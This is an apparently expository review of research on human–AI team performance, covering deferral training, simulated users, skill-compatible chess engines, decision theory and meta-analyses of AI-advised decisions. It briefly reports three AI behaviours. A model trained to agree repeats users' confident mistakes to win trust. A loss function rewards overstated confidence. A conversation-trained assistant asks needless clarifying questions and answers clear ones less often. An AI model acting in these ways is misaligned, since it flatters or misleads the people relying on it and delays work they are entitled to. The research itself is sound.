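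The two measures differ because expected utility depends on how much probability the model gave to the true answer, while realised utility depends only on whether the accepted answer was right. Suppose a model is 80% confident on 100 cases and right on 80 of them. With β = 1, the expected utility of each case is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The 80 correct answers score 0.6 each and the 20 wrong ones −0.6 each, for an average of 0.36. The team's realised utility is 80 − 20 = 60 points, or 0.6 per case. If the model's confidence is lowered below 75%, the user solves these cases instead, scoring 0.5 on each. Expected utility then rises from 0.36 to 0.5, while realised utility falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

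Raising the stated confidence to 100% without getting any more answers right would also increase expected utility, from 0.36 to 0.6. Bansal and colleagues say their measure encourages calibrated confidence, but in this example it rewards overstated confidence, which would mislead a user who trusts it.

They checked whether poor optimisation was the cause by cutting each dataset down to two features and searching exhaustively for the best linear model. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but realised utility still fell on five. Searching directly for the highest realised utility found better models on four of the six. Team-aware training could therefore have helped on those four datasets, but optimising this loss didn't find the better models.

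The gain in expected utility also depended on the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes. On the hospital data, the gain grew from 0.066 to 0.127 when the person was right 80% of the time instead of always. It shrank to 0.008 when the penalty was 3 points instead of 1, and to zero when the penalty was 5.

### Users who don't follow the rule

The assumption that most limits complementarity is that the person is equally accurate on every case. An average accuracy doesn't show that the radiologist is weaker on faint early bleeds, so training doesn't push the model to specialise in them. Training will instead increase the model's confidence wherever that is easiest, possibly on scans the radiologist already reads well.

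Real users also don't apply a precise confidence threshold. Bansal and colleagues suggest letting the simulated user sometimes reject confident advice, or replacing the confidence rule with a description of what users have learned about the system. Tesla drivers, for instance, may learn to override Autopilot in sun glare. Either change makes the loss harder to optimise, and neither covers a user who combines the advice with their own evidence. Bansal and colleagues didn't test their method with people.

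In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) simulate users whose trust depends on how often the AI agrees with them. These users keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they accept the AI's answer with a probability equal to the share of cases where they feel confident and the AI agrees with them, out of all cases where they feel confident.

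Suppose a radiologist is right on half of the scans they are unsure about, and follows a model's advice on those scans as often as the model agrees with them on the scans they are confident about. One model is right on 90% of the unsure scans but agrees on only 60% of the confident ones, so the radiologist scores 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% on the unsure scans. Another model is right on only 80% of the unsure scans but agrees on 95% of the confident ones, which gives 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%. A model's errors on the confident scans therefore matter even though the radiologist decides those alone, because disagreement there reduces trust in its advice on the unsure ones. But agreement builds trust even when the radiologist is wrong, so a model can raise the score on the unsure scans by repeating the radiologist's confident mistakes.

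Amin and colleagues prove that agreement and complementarity can conflict within a single model. Under their assumptions, which include a logistic loss and two opposing aims, as the model nears its best possible agreement, each further gain in agreement reduces its accuracy by a larger amount on cases where people are unsure. They therefore train two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers, with most weight on the cases where people are confident, and the other learns the true answers, with most weight on the cases where they are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't require a measure of the person's confidence.

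They tested this ensemble on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They used 4,644 human labels from a pilot study to simulate users, who were right on 65.1% of the images without advice.

| Adviser | AI alone | Simulated user with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
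| Model trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained on the team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble that switches between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The single model trained on the team loss achieved complementarity. The ensemble produced the best team but not complementarity, because the ensemble alone was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the team. The comparison also favours the ensemble because it uses two networks instead of one. Amin and colleagues stopped training early, at about human accuracy, so that a human could still contribute, which left the ordinary model weaker than it could have been. The simulated users followed the same rule about trust that the team loss assumed, so the experiment couldn't show whether real people follow it.

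People also make different kinds of mistakes. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups past annotators by their typical mistakes and trains a separate model for each group. A new user labels a small set of test images, and the system assigns the user to the group with the most similar errors. On a set of clothing photographs, average accuracy rose from 66.2% for the users alone to 87.8% with the system. A version without the groups reached 85.4%, so most of the gain on these photographs didn't come from adapting to the user.

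The model in L2CU makes the final decision after seeing the user's label, so these results don't show that people would accept its corrections. Pitawela and colleagues simulated the test labels from each person's measured error rates. They also excluded users who were more accurate than the underlying model, which removed 549 of 2,571 people in one experiment. In a test without that exclusion, one pathologist's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3%.

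### Chess engines with weaker partners

In many tasks the AI takes actions that a person must then build on, rather than advising on a single decision. A chess engine may choose a brilliant move that a weaker partner can't follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) trained and designed engines to avoid this. The weaker partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

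The teams played in two formats. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong engine or Maia played it, and the two couldn't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece and Maia chose the move. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an engine that plays far better than any human.

Hamade and colleagues built three partners for Maia. "Tree" searches ahead using Maia's estimates of how likely and how good each move is. "Expector" considers who might play each of the next two moves and picks the move with the best average prospects. "Attuned" is Leela with further training on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia. The table gives the tag-team results as the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

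| Engine | Paired with Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second copy of Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All three engines are much weaker than Leela but are better partners for Maia. They also won between 55% and 60% of the points in hand and brain. The last row rules out the explanation that Maia simply does better with a partner more like itself.

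Part of Expector's advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version designed only to trap the opponent scored 62.5%, while one designed only to help its own partner scored 57.0%. Radiologists have no opponent, so the 57.0% result is a better guide to what this approach could offer in medicine.

The engines also did worse when their partner didn't match the model they planned with. Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with copies of Maia that imitated 23 individual players, but had it plan using a generic Maia of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3%, although it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional engine with a very different style, Expector's score fell to 44.0%, making it a worse partner than Leela. No humans played in any of these games.

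### Rewarding the result of a whole conversation

Developers usually train chatbots to give the best next reply. This encourages a model to answer a vague request at once, even when asking a clarifying question would lead to a better result. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for what happens later in the conversation.

Their method gives a second language model a hidden goal, such as an article to write, and instructs it to act as the user. After the assistant produces a reply, the two models continue the conversation for a few turns. The training program scores the whole exchange and averages over several possible continuations. The score is

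task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Training then makes replies with higher average scores more likely.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user doesn't want. The trained model first asks what the user needs. Both replies score zero for immediate success, because one contains wrong code and the other contains none. Scoring them on the results two or three turns later favours the question, because the user's answer leads to code that passes every test.

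Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In tests with simulated users, the share of maths problems solved was 11.0% with the original model, 12.5% with the original model instructed to ask questions, and 16.5% with the trained model. They then had 201 people write documents, each with one of these three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time.

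On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the original. But it also became less likely to answer clear questions directly, doing so for 72.3% of them, down from 90.4%. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction, document quality and time, but not how people did without an assistant, so their study can't show complementarity.

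### What simulated users can establish

Simulated users let developers run thousands of conversations cheaply, but success with them may not carry over to people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was further trained on what real people typed to chatbots.

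After training with the role-playing simulator, the assistant's score from automated judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on real users' messages did.

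This doesn't overturn the user study by Wu and colleagues, who also used a role-playing simulator but trained a different model with a different reward. It shows that a large gain with a simulated user can bring no benefit to real users. Even the better assistant improved mainly in clarity, detail and sensitivity, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or the correctness of code. People may therefore prefer an assistant trained this way without making more accurate decisions with it.

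*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulators carried out the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The simulators were generally too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often as people were. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did.

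Training a simulator on human conversations isn't a complete remedy. Four simulators specially trained to behave like users or people resembled the participants less than the best general-purpose models did, partly because they followed the task instructions poorly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes another approach, in which the simulator learns both to write the user's messages and to evaluate the assistant after each turn.

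Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Simulations can reveal flaws in an objective, as they did when the FICO model became uncertain about everyone. But unless a simulator's behaviour has been compared with that of real radiologists in the same situations, it can't establish how far a radiologist's trust will fall after an obvious software mistake, or whether the radiologist will keep checking after a hundred correct answers.

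## What theory says about when a team can beat its best member

A team that always gives either the AI's answer or the person's can't be right on a case that both get wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases in the complementarity region, where the AI is wrong and the person is right. Choosing better between the two answers can only bring the team closer to that limit.

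Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same 100 scans separately, with these invented results.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The ceiling is 85 + 7 = 92. It depends on how many errors each makes and how much those errors overlap. With the same totals of 85 and 67, the radiologist could be right on none of the AI's 15 errors, for a ceiling of 85, or on all of them, for a ceiling of 100. If the errors were independent, the radiologist would be right on about ten of the 15. The actual figure is seven because the two tend to fail on the same scans.

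The team also has to find those seven scans to gain anything. Handing 20 scans to the radiologist at random would gain 1.4 correct answers on average and lose 5, so the score would fall from 85 to 81.4. Only the AI is right on 25 scans and only the radiologist on seven, so a rejector raises the score only if it is more than 3.6 times as likely to hand over one of the seven as one of the 25.

The ceiling applies when a team chooses between two finished answers, but a team that pools its evidence can exceed it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If treatment requires a chance above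 50%, neither would treat anyone alone, but together they would treat about half of the patients who have the disease.

### Why calibrated confidence isn't enough

One way to look for the seven scans is to follow whichever party is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can backfire even when both parties are perfectly calibrated. The theorem covers decisions with two possible answers, scored by the number correct, where two or more parties each state a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer.

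They call a rule reliable if, in every setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They proved that every reliable rule always gives the same party's answer, except possibly when another party's probability is exactly 0 or 1. If the favoured party's probability is exactly 50%, the rule may give either answer, but it must give the same one each time. Any other rule, including averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote, will do worse than the least accurate party in some settings.

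The 18 invented scans below, constructed as in their proof, are such a setting for the rule of following the more confident party.

| Number of scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of a bleed | AI's probability of a bleed | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No bleed | 1/3 | 3/4 | Bleed (wrong) |
| 2 | No bleed | 3/4 | 1/3 | Bleed (wrong) |
| 1 | Bleed | 1/3 | 1 | Bleed |
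| 1 | Bleed | 1 | 1/3 | Bleed |
| 6 | Bleed | 1 | 3/4 | Bleed |
| 6 | Bleed | 3/4 | 1 | Bleed |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives a 1/3 probability of a bleed to three scans, one of which shows a bleed, and a 3/4 probability to eight scans, six of which do. Each alone is right on 15 scans, but when they use the rule together, they are right on only 14.

The rule fails because each party is calibrated on average over all its cases, but not necessarily over the cases where the other party disagrees. The radiologist's estimate of 3/4 is right for six scans out of eight, but the two failures are exactly the ones the AI gives 1/3.

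Someone with past records of both parties' estimates and the true diagnoses could spot this pattern, answer "no bleed" whenever one party said 1/3 and the other 3/4, and get all 18 scans right. By the same theorem, though, this rule would do worse than either party in some other hospital where the errors fell differently. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires further structure, such as independent predictions or data on how both parties' answers jointly relate to the truth. Nobody can ensure that a person's and an AI's predictions are independent. Learning to defer relies instead on such joint data.

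The exception for certainty suggests a modest way to work together, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. A radiologist might overrule the AI only after seeing that it has marked a metal clip as a bleed. If two of the seven scans in the earlier example were that clear, the team would score 87. Being 95% confident would not be enough for the guarantee, because the radiologist might be right much less often than that when the AI disagrees.

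The theorem shows that bad settings exist for every such rule, but not that they are common. The result also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the score is instead the squared error of the stated probability, averaging the parties' probabilities never does worse than the worst party.

### Information that only the person has

Delegation avoids having to merge two probabilities, but it requires a rejector to decide whether the person or the model should handle each case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, when the person and model are both calibrated, the rejector chooses optimally only if it can distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. The finer the person's expertise, the finer the distinctions the rejector must draw. A rejector that could draw all of them might contain so much of the person's knowledge that the team would no longer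 need the person.

The rejector can't draw these distinctions when they depend on information missing from its input. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of a group of scans that look alike to the software. For half of these patients, the medical history helps the radiologist, who is right 98% of the time. For the other half, the history doesn't help, and the radiologist is right 50% of the time. The radiologist's average is 74%, so the best rejector leaves every scan to the AI and the team scores 80%. If the rejector's input showed which histories were helpful, the team would score (98 + 80)/2 = 89%.

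If a person and a model see the same data, a good enough model can in principle learn whatever the person gets from it. The best long-term reason to keep the person is therefore information that only the person has, but this is also what a rejector is least able to take into account.

When the person knows much that the model doesn't, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the two answers instead of delegating. The person then answers every case, so what they know can affect the result. Their answer alone may still not be enough. In the example, when the radiologist and the AI disagree, the AI is still more likely to be right (0.80 × 0.26 = 0.21, against 0.20 × 0.74 = 0.15, assuming independent errors). If the radiologist also says how sure they are, the team can follow them on the 98% cases and reach 89%. But the radiologist has to read every scan, which gives up the time that delegation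 would save.

Combination has the opposite weakness. When both parties look at the same data, the Bayes' theorem rule described earlier counts shared evidence twice, because it assumes independence. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that even if the model's probabilities are already the best possible, adding an informed person's answer this way makes them wrong. In their tests on photographs that both people and software had classified, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions. It did give the best combination on images of skin lesions, where the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

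### When a weaker partner helps

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much a second party can add if the combination allows for correlated errors. In their model, each party gives every possible label a noisy score. Let h and m be how well the human and the machine separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. The strength r of the pair is then given by

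r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

and a higher r always means higher accuracy. Take two people of strength 1 whose scores have a correlation of 0.7. Their r² is 2/1.7, or 1.18. Replacing one of them with a machine of strength 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4 gives 1.00/0.84, or 1.19. The machine is worse than the person it replaces but a slightly better partner, because its mistakes are more different. At a strength of 0.7 it is no longer the better partner, since r² falls to 1.11. At 0.4 it adds nothing, and r² is 1, the same as for one person alone.

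These correlations are close to what Steyvers and colleagues found when they had 145 people and five image classifiers label 4,800 distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person paired with a machine was more accurate than both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. This is a harder test than beating each member alone. If the correlation between person and machine were lower, the mixed pair could pass with a larger gap in accuracy between its members, but that gap would have a limit even with no correlation.

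Asking people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high also raised the accuracy of mixed pairs on the most distorted photographs, from 70.7% to 72.2%, when their answers were combined without correcting separately for each party's typical mistakes.

The formula assumes that someone knows how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) drops that assumption. One example is a scientist who can ask a language model for any number of forecasts but can check very few, because each check requires an experiment. If the scientist's errors and the model's are not positively correlated, and the scientist can be sure that the model's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the truth, a cautious way of using them is guaranteed to help.

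If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is much harder to get. The covariance of the errors must be less than the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, multiplied by the share of the variance in the person's signal that is noise. This limit is stricter for better experts, because their signals contain less noise. If the lowest plausible covariance is 0.4, the limit is 0.2 for a person whose signal is half noise and 0.04 for an expert whose signal is one-tenth noise.

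Byun and Wilder found that people and language models made positively correlated errors on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. They recommend training and evaluating language models for the information they add to what a person already knows, which is an argument for complementary training even when the only aim is better predictions.

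### Counting shared evidence twice

When an AI gives advice, the person has to combine it with their own judgment. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues study people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, a mistake called correlation neglect. A doctor who reads an X-ray, suspects pneumonia and then sees the AI agree may feel doubly sure, although both conclusions rest on the same shadow on the image.

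In their model, the person and the AI each average a number of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of each party's evidence (one divided by its variance) is τ_H for the person and τ_A for the AI, and that of what everyone knew beforehand is τ_0. If T is the sum of the three, the mean squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

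1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error the person would have if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by overlap. The table applies their formulas to an overlap of two-thirds, with τ_0 and τ_H both equal to 1. Lower figures are better.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
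|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

A person who ignores the overlap does slightly worse with the weakest AI's advice than alone, even though the advice contains new information. With the middle AI, this person and the AI do better together than either does alone. The strongest AI would do better alone than with this person, but a person who allowed for the overlap would still improve on it.

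When less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, its advice helps however weak the AI is. Above one-half, advice from a weak AI does harm. With the precisions in the table, complementarity is impossible once overlap reaches three-quarters. At an overlap of one-tenth, the AI alone outperforms the team only if its evidence is at least about 5.7 times as precise as the person's.

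Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, AI alone will eventually outperform a person working with AI. In their model, the person's mistake is the only cause of this, so better training or an interface that separates new evidence from old would postpone it. They also recommend training AI to predict what people miss. They have not measured overlap in any real occupation, so nobody can yet use their thresholds to decide whether a given hospital should show its doctors the AI's advice.

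### Which disagreements the team has to get right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for a team to beat both its members without modelling how either one reasons. They consider decisions with two possible answers, and start with teams that keep any answer on which the person and the AI agree. Such a team beats both members exactly when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with the person, and the AI is right in more than half of those where it sides with the AI.

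If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the condition about siding with the person matters. In the 100-scan example, suppose the team sides with the radiologist on five of the seven scans where only the radiologist is right, and on four of the 25 where only the AI is right. The team scores 85 + 5 − 4 = 86, which beats the AI's 85 and so counts as complementarity. If it sides with the radiologist on six of the 25 instead, it scores 84. A more general version of the result also covers teams that sometimes reject an answer both members gave, which raises the score when the answer is wrong and lowers it when the answer is right.

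They applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions, five of which used a simulated AI. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below come from their counts.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers kept when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
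| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

Complementarity appeared only in the last three, where the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four studies fell short of the AI mainly because they kept most of their wrong answers when it was right. They also kept at least 85% of their right answers when it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it.

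The spinal X-rays gave the largest gain, partly because clinicians corrected some errors that they and the AI had both made, which routing can't do. In 14 cases both were wrong at first, and in ten of those the clinician's final answer was right. Seeing a second opinion, even a mistaken one, may have prompted the clinician to look again.

### A test with neuroscience predictions

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether people can still add something when the AI is better than they are. The task was to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. The study used 503 judgments, each with a confidence rating, from 171 neuroscience experts on 100 such pairs. It combined these with the choices of three versions of Llama 2, an open language model, all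 slightly more accurate than the experts. A model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was the size of the difference.

They combined the answers with logistic regression. Each party's confidence counts as positive if it chose the first abstract and negative if it chose the second. The method multiplies each figure by a weight that reflects how informative that party has been, then adds the results and a constant. If the expert's weighted confidence is +0.8, the model's is −0.5 and the constant is zero, the total is 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the first abstract is real. For each pair of abstracts, they estimated the weights from the other 99 pairs.

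Adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three language models. An expert was also a better partner for a language model than another language model. The models tended to find the same pairs difficult, while the experts struggled with different ones, which is consistent with the argument about correlated errors.

This result depended on confidence. When Yáñez and colleagues kept everyone's choices but ignored how confident each member was, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams without one. But ignoring confidence did no harm on the distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues, because the image classifiers were highly confident about nearly everything.

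The experiment shows that a person can help when they are only somewhat weaker than the AI. Yáñez and colleagues chose abstracts on which the gap between people and models was small, and models that were not the best available even then. They acknowledge that a vastly superior AI might leave people with nothing to add. Language models have improved a lot since Llama 2, so the result may not hold for current ones.

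Their method also had advantages that a working team often lacks. It could learn its weights from cases with known answers, and it applied them consistently. The experts never saw the models' choices, so their judgments stayed independent of the advice. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may no longer form a separate opinion, and no formula can recover the one they would have had. The mathematics can't show how people weigh advice once they have seen it, or whether they can tell when they are right to disagree with an AI.

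## Experiments in which AI advises people

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did a task separately and together. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. The participants included doctors, students and people hired online, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code. Many experiments tried several versions of the AI or its advice, which gave 370 results to combine.

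The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To measure complementarity, they compared the person and AI working together with whichever of the two scored better on average alone.

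On average, the teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working without it. That figure may be too high, because studies seemed more likely to be published if the AI had helped people. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the results on complementarity.

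Although the average was negative, the team beat both its members in 140 (44%) of the 315 results on decision tasks scored by accuracy. Some of those wins were probably luck, but the results as a whole varied far more than chance would explain.

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the successful teams. In the table, a positive g means the team outperformed its better member.

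| Group of results | Number of results | g for complementarity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended answers) | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI's answer explained | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
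| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

Whether the person or the AI performed better alone made a significant difference, as did whether the task was to create something or to make a decision. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference, although researchers have given them far more attention.

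Compared with people working alone, teams gained more when the AI was better than the person (g = 0.74) than when it was worse (g = 0.40), so the first two rows don't show that a weaker AI is a better adviser. The baseline for complementarity is whichever of the two does better alone. When that is the person, any advice that helps the person produces complementarity, but when it is the AI, the same amount of help may leave the team performing worse than the AI alone.

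Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird teams achieved complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If half the reviews were fake, guessing would get about half of them right, so people who scored 55% had almost no basis for overruling the AI. Another possible explanation is that people and the AI made more similar mistakes on the reviews than on the birds, which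 would have left the teams less to gain.

The advantage for creation tasks is less certain, because it rests on 34 results whose average is not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that these tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as filling in standard text, that an AI can do as well or better.

More than 95% of the systems left the final choice to the person, so the meta-analysis is mainly evidence about AI-advised decisions. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on an AI's analysis of each patient before the AI made its assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the edited versions were slightly worse than summaries people wrote themselves (5.5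 against 5.8 out of 7). The average effect across all three was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

The AI systems are also old now, and the results improved even within the period. The average g for complementarity was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, so the overall loss comes from the earlier experiments. Better experimental design may explain the trend. The trend may not have continued, because AI that is far better than people is harder for a human-AI team to beat.

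### Whether participants could learn when to trust the AI

Explanations may have failed to help because participants rarely found out whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see what opportunities participants had to learn. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants the right answer after each case.

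The table shows their estimates of g for complementarity, with 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits Berger and colleagues' view that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. Suppose a bleeding detector highlights the part of the scan that triggered each warning. A radiologist who learns the true diagnoses may notice that warnings about the area around a metal clip are usually false. Without that feedback, the radiologist may just find every warning more convincing because of the highlighting.

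The evidence for this is correlational, and there isn't much of it. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned whether participants received feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other features one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

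Berger and colleagues also had case-by-case data from three studies, in which participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if they got informative feedback. Learning to follow the AI brings a team's score closer to the AI's but can't by itself raise it above the AI's. Hospitals would find it harder to provide such feedback than laboratories do, since a radiologist may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback is less useful.

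Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments have a more basic flaw. Researchers can't call a decision biased unless the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Suppose researchers tell participants that a detector flags 80% of scans with a bleed and 20% of scans without one, but not how common bleeds are. Suppose also that missing a bleed is as bad as a false alarm. If half of all scans show a bleed, a flagged scan has an 80% chance of showing one, and the participant should follow the AI. If only 5% do, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, and the participant should ignore the flag. In an experiment where half the scans show a bleed, researchers would count a participant who reasonably assumed that bleeds are rare as under-relying on the AI.

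Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The researchers' standard applied to the tasks in 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, while 25 did not and four were too poorly described to tell. In 25 of the 39, answers were also judged by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. For example, some studies paid everyone the same amount and then criticised their accuracy.

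This criticism weakens the common explanation for poor teamwork, that people irrationally trust AI too much or too little, but it casts less doubt on the scores. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that AI advice raised accuracy, and a team that scored below the AI did so whatever the reason. But if participants lacked information that real users have, the gap between the team and the AI may be smaller outside the laboratory. If real users lack it too, providing it may help more than warning them about bias.

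### Doctors working with language models

Recent trials have paired doctors with much stronger AI than most of the experiments above used. In an influential early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. One suggested explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model well.

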